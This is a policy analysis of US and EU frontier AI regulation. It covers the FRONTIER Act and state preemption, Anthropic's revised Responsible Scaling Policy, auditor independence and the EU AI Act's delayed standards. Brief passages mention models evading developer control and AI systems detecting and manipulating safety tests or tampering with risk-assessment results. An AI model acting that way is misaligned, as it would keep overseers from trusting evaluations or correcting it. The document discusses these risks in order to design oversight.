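The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California's SB 53 does. Both cover a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the harm in the last row of the table. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The federal bill adds help with cyber weapons. The June draft had no single-incident requirement and lacked two of California's exclusions, one of them for information that people can find elsewhere. The sponsors restored all three in July, which brought the bill closer to SB 53.

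The rules on incident reports changed more. In California, theft of a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output) or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The federal bill counts both even if nobody is hurt. It also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as New York does, while California allows 15 days.

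The sponsors dropped the $500 million revenue threshold in July. Under the June draft, a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell would have owed no duties, however large its models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, credits the July version with closing this loophole, since its basic duties apply to anyone who trains a model above the computation threshold. The new threshold for heavier duties would also cover different companies than California's law does. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI must publish a safety plan in California but would fall just short of the federal spending test. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish one under the federal bill but not under California law. Companies in a higher tier, with revenue above $5 billion and at least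 $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization.

The July bill also dropped protections for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists similar protections in the June draft. *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

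Copying California was practical because large developers already had to apply its definitions, and a federal law with similar duties could replace the state laws almost one for one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws that the preemption clause targets. The states therefore influenced the bill most in the areas where it would end their authority.

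### Pressure from the federal government

The push to override state AI laws began before SB 53 passed. In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That November Trump demanded one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

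On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Congress used a similar condition on highway money to get states to raise the drinking age, but the broadband condition has a weaker legal footing because the president attached it himself, to money that Congress had already approved for another purpose.

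Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the next steps. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts can interpret it differently. The order, the framework and the proposed statement do not displace any state law by themselves.

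White House pressure can still change what states do. Fiefia's bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent when, on 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died in the Senate. That June, Fiefia beat an incumbent state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

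Colorado's case is harder to interpret. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements. The federal suit probably sped up a retreat that was already under way. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, companies had lobbied against it since, and the legislature had postponed its start date in 2025. Connecticut faced the same executive order but went ahead with a broad AI law, SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed even though a technology trade group had asked him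 to veto it.

### Floors, ceilings and Section 9

A federal law can act as a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states require more, or as a ceiling, which forbids them to require more. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, California's 15-day deadline would no longer matter under either arrangement. If Illinois then demanded reports within 24 hours, its rule would survive only under a floor.

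If a single number could measure strictness, with f for the federal rule and s₁ to s₅₀ for the state rules, a developer that offers the same model everywhere would have to meet

- under a floor: max(f, s₁, …, s₅₀)
- under a ceiling: f

Under a federal floor, the strictest state therefore sets the standard for the whole country, which is why safety advocates tend to favour floors and companies tend to resist them. But it can be hard to tell which law is stricter, because laws differ in more than one respect. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, and it is unclear whether that is more protective than a 72-hour rule that covers more kinds of incidents. A floor needs a test for comparing such laws and someone to apply it.

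States also set ceilings on local regulation. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The law also has a gentler way to reduce duplication, since state officials may let a developer satisfy the duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would not let states and local governments "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. States and local governments could still apply general laws that do not target developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

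The word "new" is ambiguous. If it refers to obligations created after the act, SB 53 would remain in force. Trahan's office evidently did not mean that, since it names SB 53 as a target, but courts would make the final decision.

A more serious problem is that the preemption clause covers more companies than the federal duties do. The duties apply only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, but Section 9 defines a developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, apart from those that only deploy one. A state therefore could not require a company below the threshold to disclose its catastrophic risks, even though federal law would not require it either.

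The bill would also create a gap in time, because it sets no later start date for Section 9 and states would lose their authority on the day of enactment. Developers would have a year to publish their safety plans, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. During those months, states could not enforce the old duties even though the new ones would not yet apply. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements are ready, which Congress could do by adding one sentence.

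The June draft had a wider scope and a time limit, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) put at three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* cites Lori Trahan's office as saying the draft would have displaced a California law requiring companies to summarise their training data. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court against other state measures. The sponsors then narrowed the clause to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says this won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft.

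The same revision removed the three-year limit. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was still attacking a three-year clause. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July text should worry him more on this point, because its preemption would last until Congress repealed it. Freitas-Groff's work on state policies suggests that repeal becomes unlikely once public attention moves on. For a state that wants to regulate frontier developers in the 2030s, losing the end date could easily outweigh the benefit of the narrower scope.

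The midterm elections of 3 November changed the bargaining. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts the Democratic majority in the next Congress at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that replaces the ceiling with a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal act would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. At the end of November she had not published the full text, and Obernolte had not signed on. She has since argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that voters backed AI guardrails at the midterms and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

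H.R. 9925 was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and its entry in LegiScan's legislative database, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), records no action since. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The case for one rulebook

Companies object most to the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that federal preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, because he expects businesses to adopt AI faster without the state laws.

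The estimate depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much slower adoption reduces output, and Broadband Breakfast points out that both assumptions are CCIA's own. Federal taxes take about 17% of national output, so an extra $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output over roughly ten years. By this rough calculation, state AI laws would have to be reducing annual output by about 1% on average. That is a lot to attribute to laws that mostly regulate particular uses of AI or have only just taken effect. The figure also concerns preemption of state AI laws in general, so it gives almost no support to Section 9, which covers only three subjects and would probably leave most of the 131 laws in place.

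CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has a better argument that does not depend on the number. States can define the same product differently and impose conflicting duties. He mentioned online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do it. Such conflicts are hardest on small firms, and some may withdraw their services from a state. EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, replied that Congress should adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard and let ordinary conflict preemption deal with contradictions. Under that doctrine, federal law prevails if a company cannot obey both it and a state law. But the doctrine does not resolve conflicts between two states' laws on a point Congress has not addressed, so Butler's answer works only if the federal law is fairly comprehensive.

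Frontier safety laws are the weakest example of the patchwork of state AI laws. California's law, New York's law and Fiefia's bill in Utah all use thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue, and the revenue threshold exempts small firms from the heaviest duties. A company that prepares a safety plan for California should be able to reuse most of it elsewhere. Schruers could fairly reply that the next state to legislate doesn't have to copy California.

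### The case for state experiments

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to a 1932 dissent by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who thought that one state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country, and that others could then copy it or avoid it. Incident reporting has already worked a little like this. California set a deadline of 15 days and New York set one of 72 hours, so the federal bill's drafters could pick between them.

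This kind of experiment is hard to run on frontier models because a developer trains a model once and releases the same model nationwide. If California's law makes a model safer, the model is safer in Texas too, so comparing accidents in the two states can't show whether the law worked. States can still learn whether companies file useful reports, whether officials understand them, and how much compliance costs. These lessons are worthwhile, but they don't show whether the law prevents catastrophes.

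A strict state rule also burdens people in other states, such as a developer's customers in Texas, who have no vote in California. Supporters of state action can answer that the rule protects those customers too, and that Congress has always been free to legislate. Fiefia himself accepts part of the argument for national rules. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His division is close to the one in Section 9, even though the clause would block the core of his own bill.

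China also runs local experiments with AI policy, but the central government can end them. National ministries write the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Cities and provinces handle much of the industrial support and try out rules within the limits of national law. Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted regulations in 2022 to promote their AI industries, and Shenzhen's regulations let companies test some low-risk products before national standards exist. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls this general approach "experimentation under hierarchy", because local officials try a policy and the central government decides whether to spread it. This arrangement avoids long disputes over preemption, but a city cannot keep a stricter rule that the central government opposes, whereas California can keep SB 53 until Congress preempts it or a court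 strikes it down.

### Does delay make preemption harder?

Each new state law plausibly makes preemption harder, because it creates agencies, auditors and habits that people will defend. If so, supporters of a national standard have a reason to hurry. Preemption proposals have also narrowed steadily. In mid-2025 the House wanted to suspend state AI laws for ten years. The June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws on model development for three years, the July bill would have preempted state laws on three subjects, and Trahan's November outline would displace only weaker state laws.

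The dates support the theory less well than the trend does. The moratorium lost 99 to 1 before Newsom signed SB 53 or Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so people with a stake in those laws cannot explain the defeat. Opposition also came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. The move to a floor followed an election that could have gone the other way.

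Two older disputes suggest that a state law is harder to displace once it is operating. More than thirty states had laws on unsolicited email when Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. The act displaced most of their provisions, including a strict California statute due to take effect two weeks later. In 2022, by contrast, a bipartisan federal privacy bill stalled partly because Californians objected that it would weaken their protections. California's privacy law had been in force since 2020, and the state had created an agency that campaigned to keep it. Two cases are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, SB 53, in force since January 2026, is already harder to displace than when Newsom signed it.

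Deadlock also favours the states, because their laws stay in force unless a ceiling wins a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* concludes that the midterms made preemption by Congress far less likely and predicts that state laws will keep setting the baseline for companies. More state laws may follow, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more states. Trahan's floor faces the same obstacles as a ceiling, because Democrats are four votes short of 60 in the Senate and Trump could veto it.

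Delay therefore seems to make a ceiling harder to pass, although the election accounts for some of the change. Delay may also make a floor easier to pass, because every state that copies California reduces what companies would have to change to meet a federal minimum and gives them another reason to want a single place to file their reports.

### The first definitions

The definitions may outlast any particular law. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations moved from a presidential order to state bills and then to Congress, and it stayed in use after Trump revoked the order. It was a convenient line for a reporting rule because in 2023 it lay above every model that outside researchers knew of, but it does not mark a known boundary between safe and dangerous models. Companies and officials have since built their compliance work around it, and drafters who want a new law to fit the existing ones have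 good reason to use it again.

Developers use more computation each year, so more models exceed the threshold. But better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a dangerous model can fall below it. Suppose a worrying ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today and the computation required halves every year. A developer could produce it next year with 10²⁶ operations, which is no longer above the threshold, and the year after with 5 × 10²⁵.

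The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. The department must take advances in efficiency into account, but if those advances justified a lower threshold, only Congress could set one. The ceiling in Section 9 would keep the states from setting a lower one themselves, so every increase in the threshold would enlarge the group of developers that neither level of government may regulate on these subjects. California's law is more flexible because a state agency must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes in either direction, although the legislature has to adopt them.

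The definitions also affect what later legislators will know. From 2028 the department would send Congress an annual summary of critical safety incidents. If an AI system helped criminals commit a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the $1 billion damage threshold. Unless the frauds involved something else on the list, such as a loss of control, they would not appear in the summary. The computation threshold counts the computation used to train and later modify a model, but not the computation used to run it. A developer that gets better results by running a model for longer, or by running many copies together, therefore gets no closer to that threshold. Legislators who rely on the official figures could conclude that the law covers the important cases, because the figures include only the cases it covers.

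None of this is fixed yet. The sponsors replaced the $500 million line within seven weeks of publishing the draft, after critics pointed out the loophole. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems with little human involvement, a subject that SB 53 does not single out. Such changes are easy to make while a bill is still in draft, but after enactment each would need another majority in both chambers and a president willing to sign.

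## Company safety policies and the laws built on them

The central duty in the state AI laws came from a company, while their computation threshold came from a presidential order. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to add stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defining the early levels in detail and leaving the later ones largely blank because it could not yet specify the safeguards that much more capable models would need.

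Other developers soon wrote similar policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 companies that have done so. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to develop and publish frameworks for managing severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. No one has the power to enforce the Seoul commitments, under which each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below them.

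### A duty to follow one's own plan

California's SB 53 turned the practice of publishing safety frameworks into a legal duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes that the major developers already treated published frameworks as best practice, but that some of them reported too little. Developers above the law's computation and revenue thresholds must now write, publish and follow a safety framework. It has to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights, but the law sets no standard for any of them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier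 AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that New York and Illinois have since adopted the same template. The EU has put similar requirements into a code of practice.

How strict the law is therefore depends partly on what companies write. If a developer promises 30 days of outside testing before every release and then releases a model after 20 days, it has broken the law. Another developer that promises outside testing "where appropriate" and does none has probably complied. The second developer's model may be more dangerous, but only the first risks a fine, so companies have a reason to promise less.

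The fines are too small for this to be a powerful incentive. They can reach $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but even the smallest company required to publish a framework earns about $1.4 million a day. Bad publicity is probably the bigger deterrent, and it too mainly affects companies that made a clear promise.

There is still a good case for writing the law this way, because legislators in 2025 did not know which tests and safeguards would make sense two years later, and a company can update its methods without waiting for new legislation. Publishing the frameworks also lets employees, journalists and competitors compare them. Some duties don't depend on the framework, such as incident reporting and the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a law of this kind mostly holds companies to standards that they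 chose themselves and can change.

SB 53 makes it easy for a developer to change its safety framework. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. No agency has to approve the change, and the provision does not require the new version to protect the public as well as the old one did. Developers must update their frameworks every year in New York, according to the law firm Akerman, and in Illinois, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

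The FRONTIER Act copies the 30-day rule but would bar companies from weakening their frameworks below a federal minimum. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue the minimum requirements and would have to review them every year. How much protection they gave would depend on whether the department set real standards or just repeated the list of subjects to cover.

### The pledge to pause

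Anthropic effectively tested this arrangement when it rewrote its policy two months after SB 53 took effect. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and omits that commitment.

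Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved more demanding ones, such as protecting model weights against a major state's hackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make such a case, Anthropic will wait until it matches them.

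Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If it stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, a pause by one developer does more good when others pause too. Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Some of the security it had planned for later models may also be impossible without government help, and it saw little progress on safety in Washington.

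Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted negatively to the change. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible warning, because Anthropic would have sacrificed a great deal, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that describes the risk as unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway would attract much less attention. They also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on the RSP will drop their own pledges without adopting version 3.0's new reporting. They think Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if only collective action can solve the problem.

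Williams and Freund ended up more favourable, partly because the old pledge was weaker than it looked. Since the second version of the policy, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. A company relying on that footnote would have been tempted to argue that its own model added little risk, even when it added a lot. Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic admitted openly that it might not pause. Their argument is persuasive on honesty, but accepting it means conceding much of what critics say about company policies in general, because people had hoped the pledge would hold under exactly this kind of competitive pressure.

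The rewrite did not by itself change Anthropic's duties in California. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) had announced a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and said the RSP would remain voluntary. A developer with two documents can choose which of its promises the state may enforce. The voluntary one still has some legal force, since the ban on misleading statements would cover a company that claimed to follow a policy it was ignoring. But the ban doesn't stop the company from changing the policy.

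If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have made little difference. Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both immediately anyway. When it announced the compliance framework in December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" once competition intensified. That description is accurate, but the law still lets companies abandon commitments openly.

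Company policies also change much faster than statutes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four further revisions between February and 8 July, by which time the policy was at version 3.4. Not all revisions weaken a policy. In April, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

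To keep the conditional promises in version 3.0, Anthropic has to know how far ahead it is and how safe its competitors are, but it concedes that it will often lack this information. Outside auditors could supply some of it if all sides trusted them.

### Auditors need a duty, and a duty needs auditors

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers then removed the audit requirement in response to opponents' objections.

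Illinois was the first state to enact an independent audit requirement. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, examines its internal controls and identifies material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and to send the report to state officials.

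Because the act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, much of an auditor's work is checking whether a company kept its promises. An Illinois auditor would catch a developer that promised 30 days of testing and did 20, but would probably pass one that promised almost nothing.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt the Illinois rule and replace it with two checks. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this division because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. It would also address the weakness in SB 53, because a company that weakened its framework could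 pass the audit but still fail the independent verification.

The bill's definition of "good enough" requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. A model with expected benefits of $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage could pass, because its expected loss is $5 billion. Verifiers would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and Anthropic found the risk too uncertain to settle even with full access to its own models.

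A duty to hire auditors achieves little if they have no methods to use. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this objection to OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, pointing out that the proposed audits and risk evaluations rely on methods nobody has developed yet. A company facing a deadline would hire whoever was available. The auditor could confirm that the required documents existed and that the right committees had met, and the public would get a reassuring report with little information about the danger.

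When companies have no duty to be audited, auditors struggle to find customers. If the only potential clients are the dozen companies with published frameworks, a new audit firm has to recruit scarce specialists in the hope that a few of those companies will hire it, and any of them can refuse. Anthropic wants outside experts to review its risk reports but calls this an experiment, because no well-established organisations do such work. Williams and Freund respond that a commitment to hire such organisations would help create them.

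Lawmakers have tried several ways to solve this problem. Illinois gave about 18 months' notice, so anyone thinking of starting an audit firm knows when demand will begin. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the Commerce Department first licensed one with room for a client. They would not have to hire a verifier before one was available, but a department that opposed the law could delay the requirement for years by licensing nobody.

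Two California bills from 2025 start with the supply of AI auditors and certifiers. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to get certified without requiring it, although they might have looked for the easiest certifier. AB 1405 would set up a state registry where AI auditors enrol and where people can report misconduct by them. The registry would make auditors easier to find and discipline, but it would not give developers a reason to hire them.

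The idea of licensed verifiers spread between levels of government much as the safety framework did. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a writer from Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, describes bills, studies and pilots from California to Connecticut. IAPP reports that the June 2026 federal draft built on Illinois's audit requirement.

Companies have also promised outside checks that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators can watch how a developer trains and uses a model before release, whereas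 a yearly auditor mainly sees records. But unless a law guarantees the evaluators' access, the company can withdraw it as easily as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

### Paying for independence

Under both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. If four audit firms split a dozen clients equally, a firm that lost one client would lose a third of its revenue. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to please their clients before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business to a more generous agency, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. AI auditors may also have mixed loyalties because many of the people able to judge a frontier model learned how at one of the companies that build them and may want to work there again.

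The usual remedy is a conflict-of-interest rule. Illinois bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids pay that depends on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act has similar rules for its compliance audits. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts, but the auditor still fears losing the client. Anthropic's own policy addresses that fear more directly by requiring the company to avoid reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. However, the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic's leaders judge whether both conditions hold, although since April the trust can also ask for a review.

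The FRONTIER Act would set stricter requirements for licensed verifiers, who would have to disclose their funding and demonstrate independence from the AI industry. They would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less opportunity to negotiate a softer version. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had checked turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

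The threat of losing a licence works only if someone notices the failure, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal much about a verifier. Suppose careful checking leaves a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and careless checking leaves a 0.5% chance. The careless verifier still has a 95% chance of avoiding one for ten years. The department would therefore have to inspect how verifiers work, which requires officials with much the same expertise as the verifiers.

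Liability could give verifiers another reason to be careful, but the June draft would have shielded them from it. One argument for the shield is that a small firm could never pay for a catastrophe, and the prospect of ruin might keep good firms out of the market. But without liability, keeping verifiers careful would depend even more on the licence.

A stronger remedy would be to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to help fund its administration of the law. A state could use a similar fee to pay auditors it assigned, so that they would not lose a client by reporting problems. Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act does this. Developers would probably object to giving an auditor they didn't choose access to their most valuable secrets, and a state agency would have to be good at picking auditors. These problems seem easier to manage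 than an auditor's dependence on a handful of customers.

### Who will be able to check

Better rules on independence will not help if auditors cannot understand what they are examining, and understanding it may get harder as models improve. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An annual audit has the same problem if a developer releases several models a year.

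Models may also interfere with the evidence. Anthropic expects that AI systems could increasingly detect and manipulate tests. It also expects that they may come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments. A reviewer would then have to consider whether the system under review had tampered with the results. An outside auditor could use AI to search for signs of tampering, but the best tools might come from the company under audit or one of its competitors.

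Governments could develop the expertise themselves. National Law Review reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has begun signing voluntary agreements with developers to test models for national security risks. The June draft would have given the center $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer in the July bill's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over the same period, more than 30 times as much. The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. To use that power well, the secretary would need advisers who could recognise such a risk without relying on the developer's word.

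The first few years of auditing could matter beyond their direct results. If early audits are mostly paperwork, the firms that sell them will have a reason to resist anything more demanding. If auditors get access to models and to the people who train them, they can develop skills that later laws could rely on. Outside verification would also matter in the longer run if AI systems enforce a constitution or a treaty, as in MacAskill's scenarios. Without it, everyone else would have to trust the company that built such a system about what it was trained to do.

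## The EU AI Act and the technical standards it depends on

California's SB 53 leaves most of the detail of AI safety to the companies it regulates, while the European Union's AI Act leaves much of it to standards bodies. These are private organisations in which companies, engineers and other experts agree on technical specifications. Relying on them lets EU legislators demand more than a company would promise by itself, but part of the Act could not start on time because the standards were late.

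### How the Act delegates detail

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and applies many of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The second is AI that works as a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

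Companies that supply these systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The requirements are worded broadly. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative" and a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for either.

European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write standards that turn such requirements into procedures a company can follow. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it does not. The EU has regulated many other products this way since the 1980s.

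Following a standard is voluntary, but doing without one can be expensive. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can follow a standard by running the prescribed tests on its training data and keeping the results. Otherwise, it must decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" means, and it may have to defend its answer to regulators in 27 countries who disagree with each other. Standards matter even more to suppliers of biometric systems, who need an outside certifier unless they apply harmonised standards in full, in which case they may assess their own compliance.

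Each national government must also name authorities that supervise its market and approve certifiers. Although EU law overrides national law, the EU needed private committees and 27 governments to finish their work before the high-risk rules could operate as planned. The Act and the standards complement each other, as a legal duty to be audited and a supply of qualified auditors do.

### How the deadline moved

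The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the standards would not be ready by August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to take effect. Many member states were also late in naming their authorities.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. As Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains, the Annex III duties would have started once standards were available and a transition period had passed, and no later than 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and the member states' governments replaced this link to standards with fixed dates.

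| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I (products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

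For the new Annex III date, legislators chose the latest date in the Commission's proposal. There was a good argument for fixing the date, because the proposal would have given the people writing the standards some control over when the duties began, and many of them work for companies that will have to comply. But the duties will now start whether or not the standards exist, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out.

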